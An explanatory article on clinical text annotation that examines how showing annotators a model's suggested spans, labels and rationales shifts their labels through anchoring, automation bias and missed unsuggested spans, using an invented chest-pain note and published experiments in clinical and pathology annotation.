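# Showing clinical annotators a model's suggestions and reasoning: effects on their labels and on the models trained on them

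## Clinical annotation and the exchange between model and annotator

In clinical annotation, an annotator marks the exact stretch of text that matters in a medical record, called the *span*, and gives it a *label* from an agreed list. This turns notes that clinicians wrote for one another into data for research, or for training and testing computer models. Both steps used to be mostly manual. A language model can now propose the spans, the labels and a reason for each, and the annotator can look at these proposals while deciding what to record. The recorded labels may then be used to instruct, train or test a model, sometimes the same model that made the proposals.

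### What the labels are for, and who makes them

A hospital's structured fields, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory values, miss much of what happens to patients. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that free the immune system to attack a tumour, can also make it attack the lungs, liver, bowel or heart. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, cite an estimate that diagnosis codes catch only about 68% of these reactions, even when the patient is hospitalised. Safety reporting therefore depends on people reading the clinical notes.

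Cancer registries, which track how common each cancer is and how patients fare, depend on the same kind of reading. In the United States, registrars read reports and record the tumour's site, its stage and the dates of diagnosis and treatment in standard codes, as Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*. Other annotators work on the cohort for a single study, the group of patients it will follow or compare. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had decided where each patient's "line of therapy" ended and the next began, because researchers often compare patients who have reached the same line. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions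 on Decision Making*, describe the main purpose of annotating clinical text as producing data to train better models.

The annotators are not always doctors. The registrars in the hospital system that Fuchs and colleagues examined are certified Oncology Data Specialists. Of the 17 people who completed Gallifant and colleagues' user study, 16 were clinical research coordinators and one was a research nurse. The scoping review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* counted 33 studies that scored models against human labels. Clinicians made the labels in 22 studies and trained non-experts, such as medical students, made them in 10; one study gave no details.

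### Why the work is slow and the answers differ

Fuchs and colleagues report that a single registry case takes multiple hours and that the state's research-ready data can arrive up to three years late. Patients in their dataset had a median of 202 reports each. Even when Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues needed only pain and improvement scores for 26 patients, in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026), manual review took about half an hour per patient. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (2026), by Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, five clinicians took 15 months to label 300 intensive-care notes while fitting the task around their clinical work.

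Annotators spend some of that time decoding the notes. Levy and colleagues give the example "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc", in which "Pt" could mean patient or physical therapist, and "dc" could mean stopping a drug or discharging a patient. Their annotators had to map each span to one of more than 400,000 medical concepts, and a note can require over a hundred annotations. Context usually settles what an abbreviation means, but the annotator's decision is harder when the writer never recorded the deciding fact. A myeloma patient who pauses a pair of drugs and then resumes them may have had a planned break, or may have relapsed and started treatment again. In the data of Oni and colleagues, clinicians counted the resumption of one common pairing of drug classes as a new line of treatment in 8 of 17 cases (47.1%).

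### One chest-pain note, seen three ways

The running example is an invented emergency note. The labels come from OPQRST, a mnemonic that emergency staff use to question patients about an acute symptom: onset, provocation or palliation (what makes it worse or better), quality (what it feels like), region or radiation (where it is and where it spreads), severity, and time (how long it has lasted and how it has changed). The annotator marks only what concerns the chief complaint and leaves a label empty if the note has no relevant information. Both rules come from *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (Luo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

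An unassisted annotator sees the list of labels and this text:

> 58-year-old male presents with chest pain. Started around 6 this morning, went away, then came back about an hour before arrival and has not let up since. Pressure in the middle of the chest, goes into the left arm. Worse on the stairs, better sitting down. One nitroglycerin helped a little. Also c/o chronic low back pain, 7/10 today. Mild SOB. Denies nausea, no diaphoresis.

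("C/o" means "complains of", "SOB" means shortness of breath, and diaphoresis is sweating.) Most of the labels are easy to place. Onset takes some thought because the pain began twice. Severity is easy to mislabel, since the only score in the note is for the back pain, and the label should stay empty.

Now suppose that a model has read the note beforehand. Each span or label that it proposes to the annotator is a *suggestion*, and filling in suggestions before the annotator opens the document is *pre-annotation*. The same note then looks like this:

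> 58-year-old male presents with chest pain. Started around 6 this morning, went away, then came back **about an hour before arrival** (onset) and **has not let up since** (time). **Pressure** (quality) in the **middle of the chest** (region), goes **into the left arm** (radiation). Worse on the stairs, better sitting down. **One nitroglycerin helped a little** (palliation). Also c/o chronic low back pain, **7/10** (severity) today. Mild SOB. Denies nausea, no diaphoresis.

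The annotator can accept, change or delete each suggestion, and can add spans the model left out. In the third version, the model also supplies a *rationale*, the reason for a label. A rationale can be highlighted evidence or written text. People can give rationales too, and Nagoor and colleagues had their clinicians mark the words that influenced each label. The table shows the model's suggestions, its written reasons, and the spans a careful unassisted annotator would mark.

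| Label | Unassisted annotator | Model's suggestion | Model's written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | around 6 this morning | about an hour before arrival | The present episode began when the pain returned. |
| Provocation | Worse on the stairs | none | none |
| Palliation | better sitting down | none | none |
| Palliation | One nitroglycerin helped a little | One nitroglycerin helped a little | The drug reduced the pain. |
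| Quality | Pressure | Pressure | This word describes how the pain feels. |
| Region | middle of the chest | middle of the chest | This is the site of the pain. |
| Radiation | into the left arm | into the left arm | The pain spreads to the arm. |
| Severity | none | 7/10 | A score out of ten gives the severity of pain. |
| Time | has not let up since | has not let up since | This is the course of the pain since it returned. |

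The model's onset label is debatable, and a physician who cares about the current episode might prefer it. Its severity label is plainly wrong, although the written reason is true as a general statement and reads smoothly. The model also skipped the sentence about the stairs, and because it gives reasons only for what it marks, nothing on the screen draws attention to that sentence.

### Measuring accuracy

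Researchers score a model or a person against *reference labels*, often called a gold standard, which they treat as correct. People produce these labels too. In the pilot rounds of Gallifant and colleagues, a physician and a research coordinator labelled the same notes, resolved their differences by discussion and sent the cases that needed a ruling to a senior oncologist. Nagoor and colleagues instead kept only the notes on which their annotators largely agreed. At least four of the five annotators chose the same label for 110 of the 300 notes, and all five did so for 32.

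*Unassisted labels* come from annotators who have not seen the model's output for the document. Schwartz and colleagues created their reference labels this way, using two reviewers who worked independently and then resolved their disagreements. The reviewers still missed one pain score that the model found, so unassisted labels can also contain mistakes.

The scores below use the unassisted column of the table as the reference. *Precision* is the share of the model's suggestions that are correct. The model made seven and got five right, so its precision is 5/7, or 0.71. *Recall* is the share of the reference spans that the model found, here 5/8, or 0.63. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct suggestions divided by the number of suggestions plus the number of reference spans, here 10/15, or 0.67. These scores count a suggestion as correct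 only if it matches a reference span exactly. A looser rule would accept "the middle of the chest" for "middle of the chest".

### Measuring agreement

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who guessed would agree some of the time, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e the proportion expected by chance, then

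kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a hypothetical case from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, so the observed agreement is p_o = 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, the expected agreement would be 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 on "abnormal" and 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 on "normal", so p_e = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.33/0.48, or 0.69.

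The correction for chance agreement can be large in real annotation. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, annotators looked for such language in 1,771 obstetric notes. They agreed 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.4, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works in more situations. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered categories in which small disagreements should count less than large ones. It estimates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses a separate rate for each person. For the two obstetricians, 15 of the 40 pooled ratings are "abnormal". Two ratings drawn from that pool without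 replacement would differ 48% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.48, again 0.69.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the question. In Nagoor and colleagues' study, five clinicians judged whether the writer of a note believed the patient was improving, and their Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two annotators) was 0.19. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* gives a kappa of 0.957 over 1,000 radiology reports for judging whether a report affirms a finding or rules it out. The annotation took an estimated three hours per hundred reports.

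Agreement compares annotators' labels with one another, while accuracy compares them with reference labels. Much of the evidence on assisted annotation depends on this distinction. If ten annotators all accept a model's incorrect suggestion of 7/10 for the severity of chest pain, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. The same formula can be used for both measures. As Vanbelle and colleagues point out, F1 is the same as the "proportion of positive agreement" between two raters. An F1 between two annotators therefore measures agreement, while an F1 against reference labels measures accuracy only to the extent that those labels are right.

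Accuracy and agreement can also differ widely within the same data. When the coordinators in Gallifant and colleagues' study worked without the model, 76% of their severity grades for current reactions matched the reference. Alpha for the same kind of grade was only 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.51 on the other. This is probably because most notes mention few of the six reactions under study, which makes "absent" an easy grade to get right and to agree on by chance.

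### The loop from suggestion to label and back

Luo and colleagues withheld the model's reasoning steps from the physician who annotated their emergency notes. For future work, they proposed showing the annotator the model's extractions and reasoning to improve the labels, and using the annotator's feedback to improve the model's suggestions.

In order, the steps of such an exchange are these:

1. The model reads a note and produces spans, labels and perhaps rationales.
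2. The annotation software displays some or all of that output. Levy and colleagues' system could offer ten candidate labels after the clinician had chosen a span, or it could fill in span and label together.
3. The annotator reads the note and the output, and makes a judgement.
4. The software records the resulting label, often with no trace of what the annotator would have marked alone.
5. The label returns to the model, or to its successor, as a change to the prompt, as training data or as test data.

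The model can influence the annotator at the third step. A person's judgement may drift towards a value they have already seen, which is called *anchoring*. For example, an annotator who would have chosen 6 this morning might settle for an hour before arrival. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine and therefore following its wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag. An annotator would show this bias by accepting the 7/10 on the model's authority, or by passing over the stairs because the model had marked nothing there.

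The effect of an annotator's decision on the model depends on how the decision is fed back. Oni and colleagues used the prompt, adding the clinicians' decisions to the model's instructions after each round of review as precedents for later patients. If an annotator left the 7/10 in place, such a precedent would show the model a back-pain score recorded as the severity of chest pain, whereas deleting the score would teach the model not to make that error.

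In *Augmenting large language models to predict social determinants of mental health*, experts refined a language model's annotations of hospital notes, and a separate classifier then learned from the refined labels. The classifier can also learn any mistakes the experts leave uncorrected. Levy and colleagues warned that a model trained on labels that merely repeat its own output grows more confident in its errors. This is the harmful form of the *feedback loop*, the cycle in which a model's output shapes the labels later used to prompt, train or test it.

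Model suggestions that influence test labels affect how models are scored without changing the models themselves. For *Digital Registrar*, a system that extracts data from pathology reports, two pathologists edited drafts written by a language model, and a third settled their disagreements. The resulting labels served as the gold standard. If the mistaken 7/10 for severity survived this kind of editing, the model that suggested it would gain a point, and a model that correctly left severity empty would lose one. No score computed from those labels could reveal the error.

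## How suggested spans and labels change what clinicians mark

The wrong 7/10 in the chest-pain note does damage only if annotators leave it in place. Measuring how often they would requires knowing which suggestions are wrong and recording what each annotator does with them. Levy and colleagues did this in 2021 by logging every action in their software and deliberately making its suggestions worse in some conditions.

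They recruited 18 people from nine American medical institutions and describe them as clinicians, although only four had finished medical school. Eight were in their third year and six in their fourth. Each participant worked on de-identified critical-care notes for about eight hours in total, at $20 an hour. The software produced its suggestions with older search techniques and by matching words in the note against a medical vocabulary, rather than with a language model, so its mistakes probably differed from those of a current model.

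### Choosing a label from a list of ten

In the first stage, participants selected the spans themselves and then chose a label for each from the more than 400,000 concepts. Five had only a search box. Six also saw a list of ten candidate labels, which included a correct one 83% of the time. The other seven saw a weakened list. Levy and colleagues had removed the correct label for a quarter of the less obvious terms (those whose wording matched no name or synonym in the vocabulary), so this list included a correct label only 73% of the time. Everyone first annotated eight practice snippets with feedback. The practice lists were wrong about as often as the real ones, so participants had a fair chance to learn how far to trust them.

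Both versions of the list halved the median time to label a span, from 6 seconds to 3. Participants took 2 seconds when a correct label was among the ten suggestions. When the standard list didn't include one, they took 10 seconds, the same as people who had no list for those terms. Participants with the standard list also marked more spans, 375 on average against 337, perhaps because the work tired them less.

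Overall accuracy did not fall. It was measured by total recall, the share of the 335 reference annotations for which a participant marked the right span and gave it a correct label. Median total recall was 80% with the standard list and 76% with either the weakened list or no list. The four-point difference was not statistically significant.

The software also recorded how often participants went beyond the list and ran a search of their own:

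| List shown | Terms with a correct label on both lists | Terms with a correct label on neither list | Terms whose correct label was missing only from the weakened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Weakened | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Most of these results are reassuring, since participants seldom searched when the correct label was shown and usually searched when it was not. The exception is at the bottom right, where participants searched less often than they did for the terms in the middle column (73% against 82%), even though the list lacked a correct label in both cases.

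The two kinds of term differ in what a user would expect of the software. The software had failed on the terms in the middle column without any interference, and participants seem to have learned roughly which terms these were. It could normally handle the terms in the last column, so when the list for one of them held nothing suitable, some participants concluded that nothing suitable existed. They recorded "Diastolic CHF", a form of heart failure, as having no matching concept, or settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right answer was "echocardiogram".

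On these terms, average total recall was 53% with the weakened list and 76% in both the standard-list and no-list groups, so a list lacking an expected label was worse than no list. The missing searches are enough to explain the loss. Participants who did not search could not reach the correct label, and if the 73% who did search had succeeded as often as people without a list, recall would have been 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%. The lists did little harm on the terms that the software had failed on from the start, where median recall was 52% without a list, 49% with the standard list and 48% with the weakened one.

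Only one participant said in the survey that the suggested labels could create a bias towards whatever was available. This participant also had the highest label accuracy on the terms for which the software had no correct label. A single case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that annotators who are wary of the list search more readily.

### Opening a note with the spans already marked

For the second stage, Levy and colleagues randomly reassigned the same participants and gave them new notes with 449 reference spans. All of them now had the standard list of labels whenever they selected a span, and three people received no other help. For the rest, the software had already marked and labeled any text that exactly matched a name in the vocabulary. This pre-annotation covered 76% of the reference spans. All the marked spans were correct, as were about 85% of the labels.

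Four participants saw these suggestions without confidence flags. Five saw them flagged as high or low confidence, and the flags were informative, since 90% of the high-confidence labels were right, compared with 70% of the low-confidence ones. Another five saw unflagged suggestions mixed with false spans, which Levy and colleagues took from real mistakes by two established extraction programs. They report 21 false spans in describing the design but 32 in the results, and the group sizes add up to 17, not 18. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the findings, but the groups were very small, with only three people in the comparison group.

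Pre-annotation can go wrong in three ways: the annotator can accept a wrong label, accept a span that should not be there, or fail to add a span the software missed. The logs allow an estimate of each.

**Accepting a wrong label.** A model can mark the right span but give it a wrong label that looks plausible at a glance. For example, it might label "into the left arm" in the chest-pain note as region instead of radiation, which looks plausible because an arm is a region of the body. The median participant left 17% of such wrong labels unchanged. Ten people accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient's persistent cough. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for "apical ballooning", a heart problem. In both cases the screen showed that the label belonged to the wrong category, but the participants who accepted it had not made the one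 click that would have shown its definition.

The confidence flags made no noticeable difference, even for labels marked as doubtful, and participants said they paid little attention to them. Differences between participants were much larger. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. Ability does not explain this spread, since the person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than their group's average in the first stage, and the person who accepted 8% had been less accurate.

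**Accepting a false span.** The 7/10 for the back pain is an error of this kind. The five participants who received false spans kept 33% of them on average, and none kept less than 16%. Three of the five kept "of the superior segment branch", which includes a needless preposition, and two kept "medical conditions. Exam", which runs across the end of a sentence. Another false span was "sister", which is not a clinical concept. No participant in the other groups marked any of these three spans, so the suggestions must have caused the marks.

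People who kept more false spans also tended to accept more wrong labels (rank correlation 0.70). This could mean that some annotators generally trust software more than others do. But only five people saw false spans, and with so few people a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

**Failing to add what the model missed.** In the chest-pain note, the model did not mark "Worse on the stairs, better sitting down". The second half of this sentence is easier for an annotator to overlook than the first. Nothing has been marked as provocation, so someone checking the list of labels might notice the gap. Palliation looks finished because the nitroglycerin is already marked.

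The clearest harm in the experiment was that participants with pre-annotation missed more of the reference spans that the software had not suggested. The median participant with pre-annotation marked 58% of these spans, compared with 74% for the median participant without it. For compound terms, the figures were 31% and 64%. Everyone who worked without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right ventricle of the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

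Because a comparison with three people would be weak evidence on its own, Levy and colleagues also compared each participant with their own performance in the first stage, looking only at terms for which the matching method would have made no suggestion. Recall of these terms fell by 12% on average among participants who now had pre-annotation and rose by 4% among those who did not. Only one person with pre-annotation improved. The interaction between the stage and the presence of suggestions was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The drop appeared once the software began to mark spans; in the first stage, participants with and without a list of labels had not differed significantly on these terms.

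The participants did not notice that their recall of unsuggested spans had dropped. In the exit survey, all of them said that pre-annotation had made it easier to mark the remaining spans. One reported making sure to double-check for parts that were not annotated, but their recall of these spans had fallen from 63% to 37%. Another, whose recall had barely changed (63% to 62%), said that the suggestions freed up attention for the unmarked text. Screen recordings showed some of the faster participants going through the suggested spans first, sometimes in under a second each, before scanning the rest of the note. Earlier accuracy again did not predict whose recall would fall most.

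### Why the totals still improved

Despite the omissions, participants with pre-annotation had slightly higher total recall than those without. A rough calculation from the medians shows why. Out of every 100 reference spans, the software marked 76 and correctly labeled about 62 of those. Participants with pre-annotation accepted nearly all of the 62, while the median participant without it found 89% of them, so pre-annotation gained about six spans. On the 24 spans the software had not marked, recall was 58% with pre-annotation and 74% without, a loss of about four spans.

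Pre-annotation added common terms that the vocabulary already listed and that a tired reader had skipped. But annotators marked fewer of the terms that the software did not recognise, and a future model would have the most to learn from those. Levy and colleagues consider pre-annotation potentially useful if people will use the labels directly, and riskier if the labels will train another model.

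The time savings were small too. With a correct suggestion, choosing the label took a median of 5 seconds instead of 7. With a wrong label, participants were on average 5 seconds slower than people working without suggestions, because they first had to recognise the mistake. If a correct label saves 2 seconds and a wrong one adds 5, about 71% of the labels must be correct before pre-annotation saves any time. At the 81% measured in the results, the saving is less than a second per suggestion, and each false span adds another 5 seconds. These timings leave out the reading before a click. Participants still described the suggestions as a large time-saver, but the logs do not support this.

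Participants may have been less careful than they would be at work, since mistakes had no consequences. The results also may not carry over to simpler tasks. Someone choosing among 400,000 labels knows that a list of ten must be incomplete, but has no such reminder when a model answers a single yes-or-no question.

### Earlier and parallel experiments on pre-annotation

Researchers had been testing pre-annotation for years, mainly to make annotation cheaper. *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2012) used dictionaries to pre-fill diagnoses, signs and symptoms in 1,655 clinical notes and 900 clinical trial announcements. *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2014) used a larger set of 1,400 announcements. Trial announcements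 are public and contain none of the private shorthand that makes patient records hard to read.

*Evaluating the Effects of Noninteractive and Machine-Assisted Interactive Manual Clinical Text Annotation* (South, 2014) reports two experiments from a doctoral dissertation. In the first, nine part-time annotators marked medical problems, treatments and tests, and some of the annotators received suggestions looked up in medical vocabularies. In the second, seven annotators looked for names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. For about half of their documents, they had the output of a de-identification program and a tool that suggested repeats of whatever they had just marked.

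In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, Kuo, Huh and colleagues (2018) tested CLEAN, a new system that pre-annotates text, with only two users, a physician and a graduate student. The two annotated 84 notes for 87 kinds of information about heart failure and Kawasaki disease, a rare childhood illness. They used CLEAN for half of the notes and an established tool without suggestions for the other half.

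*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also had two annotators, who searched three sets of 700 Australian pathology reports for identifying details. For one set, the second annotator reviewed the first one's work; for another, both worked independently; and for the third, both corrected the output of a rule-based program.

The table gives the main results. Scores are F1 against each experiment's own reference labels, except for Lingren and colleagues' 2014 results, which are given as Kuo and colleagues quote them.

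| Experiment | Time without suggestions | Time with suggestions | Quality without suggestions | Quality with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingren and colleagues, 2012 | baseline | 2.89% to 29.1% less per item | baseline | no reduction in agreement or performance |
| Lingren and colleagues, 2014 | baseline | 13.85% to 21.5% less per item | baseline | no reduction in agreement or performance |
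| South, medical concepts in whole notes | 9.7 seconds per annotation | 10.0 seconds | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| South, identifying details | 13.7 seconds per annotation | 13.6 seconds | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Kuo and colleagues | 8.3 minutes per note | 7.3 minutes | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Jonnagaddala and colleagues | 37.4 hours (with review) or 55.2 hours (independent) | 27.75 hours | 0.978 or 0.966 | 0.971 |

Time savings range from none to half, and much of this variation probably comes from the quality of the suggestions. The de-identification program in South's second experiment was trained on another health system's notes. Its precision on the new documents was 0.42 and its recall 0.20, so annotators spent their time deleting suggestions. Jonnagaddala and colleagues first adapted their program by adding Australian names and places to its dictionaries. They treated the effort this took as minimal and did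 not count it. Kuo and colleagues found no significant difference in time when they compared the two tools directly (p = 0.188), although CLEAN was faster in a model that adjusted for the length and content of the notes. They also cite an older experiment in which two annotators with suggestions worked more slowly than two without.

Only Lingren and colleagues reached a clear conclusion about bias. In 2012, they concluded that dictionary suggestions reduced the cost of annotation "without introducing bias in the process". Kuo and colleagues reported better annotation but did not test for bias. Jonnagaddala and colleagues called the quality of pre-annotation unreliable compared with having one annotator review another's work, but elsewhere found little difference in quality. They recommended review by a second annotator.

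South was the most sceptical and advised caution. The dissertation describes the omission effect as a risk, because annotators who are given very precise suggestions may only correct them and never add the spans that the program missed. Suggestions did not improve overall quality in either experiment. The drop in the first was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07), and it could partly reflect differences between the groups, since annotators mostly stayed in one condition. The drop in the second was significant (p = 0.002).

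### Why earlier studies could miss the bias

The main reason is the choice of outcome. An overall score counts every annotation, and most suggestions are either right or easy to correct. An annotator who receives the model's seven suggestions for the chest-pain note might correct the onset, leave the 7/10 unchanged and add nothing about the stairs or sitting down. This gives six correct marks out of seven, against eight reference spans, for an F1 of 12/15, or 0.80. An unassisted annotator who overlooks the left arm and the nitroglycerin and wrongly marks "Mild SOB" as a quality of the pain also scores 0.80. F1 does not show that the assisted annotator's remaining errors are all the model's errors, while the unassisted annotator's were made independently of the model.

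Agreement between annotators is an even poorer test, since shared mistakes raise it. In South's de-identification experiment, annotators linked different mentions of the same person. Their agreement on these links was 0.91 with suggestions and 0.60 without, but their F1 against the reference labels was no better, at 0.81 with suggestions and 0.83 without. Gallifant and colleagues' trial on immune-related adverse events raises the same problem for language models.

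In the same experiment, the overall F1 moved by only three points, but annotators' precision in one category fell sharply when they had suggestions. The program often wrongly labelled medical terms that contain a person's name, such as "Foley catheter", as people's names. Of the spans that annotators marked as the name of an "other person" (not a patient, relative or health worker), 80% were correct when they worked alone and 6% when they had suggestions. The reference labels had only 15 true examples, so a modest number of uncorrected false suggestions was enough to outnumber them. Even so, these annotators were evidently keeping false spans, as Levy and colleagues' participants did later.

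The reference labels were another weak point. The physician who produced them for Kuo and colleagues worked in CLEAN and started from the same pre-annotations that the test users later saw. Any error that the physician left in place would have favoured test users who left it too. The notes that users annotated in CLEAN were also easier for the pre-annotation software, which alone reached an F1 of 0.791 on them and 0.695 on the notes for the other tool. That gap is wider than the improvement credited to CLEAN (0.896 against 0.820), so the choice of notes may explain part of the improvement. Because the two tools also had different interfaces, the experiment could not isolate the effect of the suggestions.

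Jonnagaddala and colleagues built their reference labels by combining both annotators' work and discussing any conflicts. If the program missed a name and neither annotator added it, no conflict arose, and the name was also missing from the reference labels. We know the annotators added some spans because the program had found only 82% and 85% of those in their reviewed versions. How many spans they both overlooked is unknown, though the other authors may have caught some when they checked 5% of the annotations.

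An experiment with two annotators also gives little information about annotators in general. In Levy and colleagues' study, the share of wrong labels that each person accepted had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The average for two people would therefore have a standard error of about 10 points, more than half of the median rate of 17%. One person accepted 58% of the wrong labels, so a two-person study that included them would find a large bias, while a study of two sceptics would find almost none. Levy and colleagues note that earlier studies generally had between two and four annotators.

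The older suggestions came from dictionaries, whose mistakes may be easier to spot because they are repetitive. CLEAN's users complained that it labelled every mention of "history" as past medical history, which they had to keep deleting. An annotator soon learns to expect a mistake like that. But the pre-annotations in Levy and colleagues' second stage also came from exact matches with a vocabulary, and they still led people to overlook unmarked spans. The use of dictionaries may therefore explain why annotators caught many wrong labels, but it does not protect against omissions. Predictable errors are also similar to the terms in the first stage that participants knew to search for. Annotators using a language model that is usually right but occasionally wrong in an unfamiliar way would be more like the participants whose list lacked a label they expected to find.

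## How far annotators move toward the model's answer

An annotator who leaves a wrong suggestion in place may have given up a correct answer or never had one. Levy and colleagues counted the wrong labels that survived, but they could not tell from their logs what each annotator would have chosen without the suggestion. Measuring how far a model's answer moves annotators requires two judgements of the same case, one made without the answer and one with it.

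### Anchoring, automation bias and justified deference

Annotators can reach the model's answer for different reasons, but the recorded label is the same whatever the reason. In the chest-pain note, anchoring can draw an annotator to the model's onset label, which is debatable but not clearly wrong. Automation bias, such as keeping the 7/10 because the annotator trusts the model, leaves a clear error.

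Suppose a trainee can't tell whether "into the left arm" counts as region or radiation, but knows that the model got this distinction right in 95 of the last 100 notes. Accepting the model's label is *justified deference*, which means relying on a source because it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. Accepting it would still have been reasonable if the label turned out to be wrong.

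*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias and uses the word for any systematic shift toward a model's estimate, whether the shift helps or harms. Anchoring in this sense measures influence, and whether that influence was an error depends on how good the advice was and what the person could have checked.

### Measuring the movement

For numerical judgements, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

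weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates from a tissue image that 40% of the cells are tumour cells. The model's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist then settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5, because the pathologist moved half of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept the first estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the model's. A final estimate of 30% would give −0.5, a move away from the model's estimate, and 70% would give 1.5, a move past it.

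The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the advice were 42%, a change from 40% to 45% would give a weight of 2.5. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides reversals and overshoots. Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the size of the change by the sum of that change and the distance still left to the advice. Their version also gives 0.5 for the worked example and always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the change was toward or away from the advice. In that example, a pathologist who retreats from 40% to 30% scores 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way toward the model's answer.

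Every version also has the problem that people rarely give the same estimate twice. If the true figure is 60%, the pathologist who first answered 40% might well answer 50% on a second look without any model, and the formula would still return 0.5. Measuring how much of the movement would have happened anyway requires a group that repeats the task without advice.

Labels such as region and radiation have no halfway point. For categories, the equivalent measure is the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns:

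overturning rate = correct first judgements changed to the model's wrong answer / correct first judgements followed by wrong advice

If an annotator labels 50 spans correctly, then sees a wrong suggestion for each and adopts 6 of them, the rate of switching to a wrong label is 12%. Dividing by all assisted judgements would make the figure smaller, because it would include cases where the advice was right and the annotator had no chance to make this error. Correct advice can fix wrong first judgements, so a project also needs the rate of these corrections to know whether suggestions help on balance.

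### When moving toward the model is right

Averaging two estimates usually reduces error, because the mistakes partly cancel. If neither source is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight on the model = V_person / (V_person + V_model)

where V is the variance of each source's errors. Equally accurate sources deserve equal weight, which fits the 50% that Rosbach and colleagues cite as a rational use of independent advice. If the pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the model's 10, the best weight is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69, and the pathologist should go from 40% to about 54%. If the model's is 30 points, the best weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 44%.

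People tend to underuse advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, which is too little when the adviser is as accurate as they are. People moved about 45% of the way toward advice from algorithms, and general practitioners moved 54% of the way toward an algorithm's assessment of cancer risk.

Moving toward the model's answer is an error when annotators give it more weight than the model's record warrants, or when they give it the usual weight even though the evidence in that case contradicts it. Moving toward the 7/10 is an error of the second kind. The model may have an excellent record on severity scores, but the words "chronic low back pain" appear beside this one, and an annotator who reads them can see that they contradict the model's answer. Annotators nearly always have the evidence in front of them, so a good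 track record justifies less deference than it would if they had nothing to check.

The assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to the annotator's can also fail. A model trained on labels from similar annotators probably shares some of their misreadings, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion would be. Even when an annotator defers sensibly, a project meant to collect the annotator's own reading loses it.

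### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentage, the share of a sample's cells that are tumour cells. This is hard to estimate by eye because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cell types differ greatly in size. Laboratories need the figure because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. A pathologist who overestimates a sample below that threshold may trust a false negative result.

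The group consisted of 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Working alone, they first made estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with a model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues used a real model that they had trained on one collection of breast-cancer images. They applied it to images from three collections, so it was highly accurate on about half of the images and clearly off on the rest. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) is an earlier report of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

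With the model's help, the experts' average distance from the reference value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a regression that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the model's estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the model's had 0.44. The 0-to-1 version of the weight of advice averaged 0.51. The experts moved roughly halfway toward the model's estimate, much like the pathologist in the worked example.

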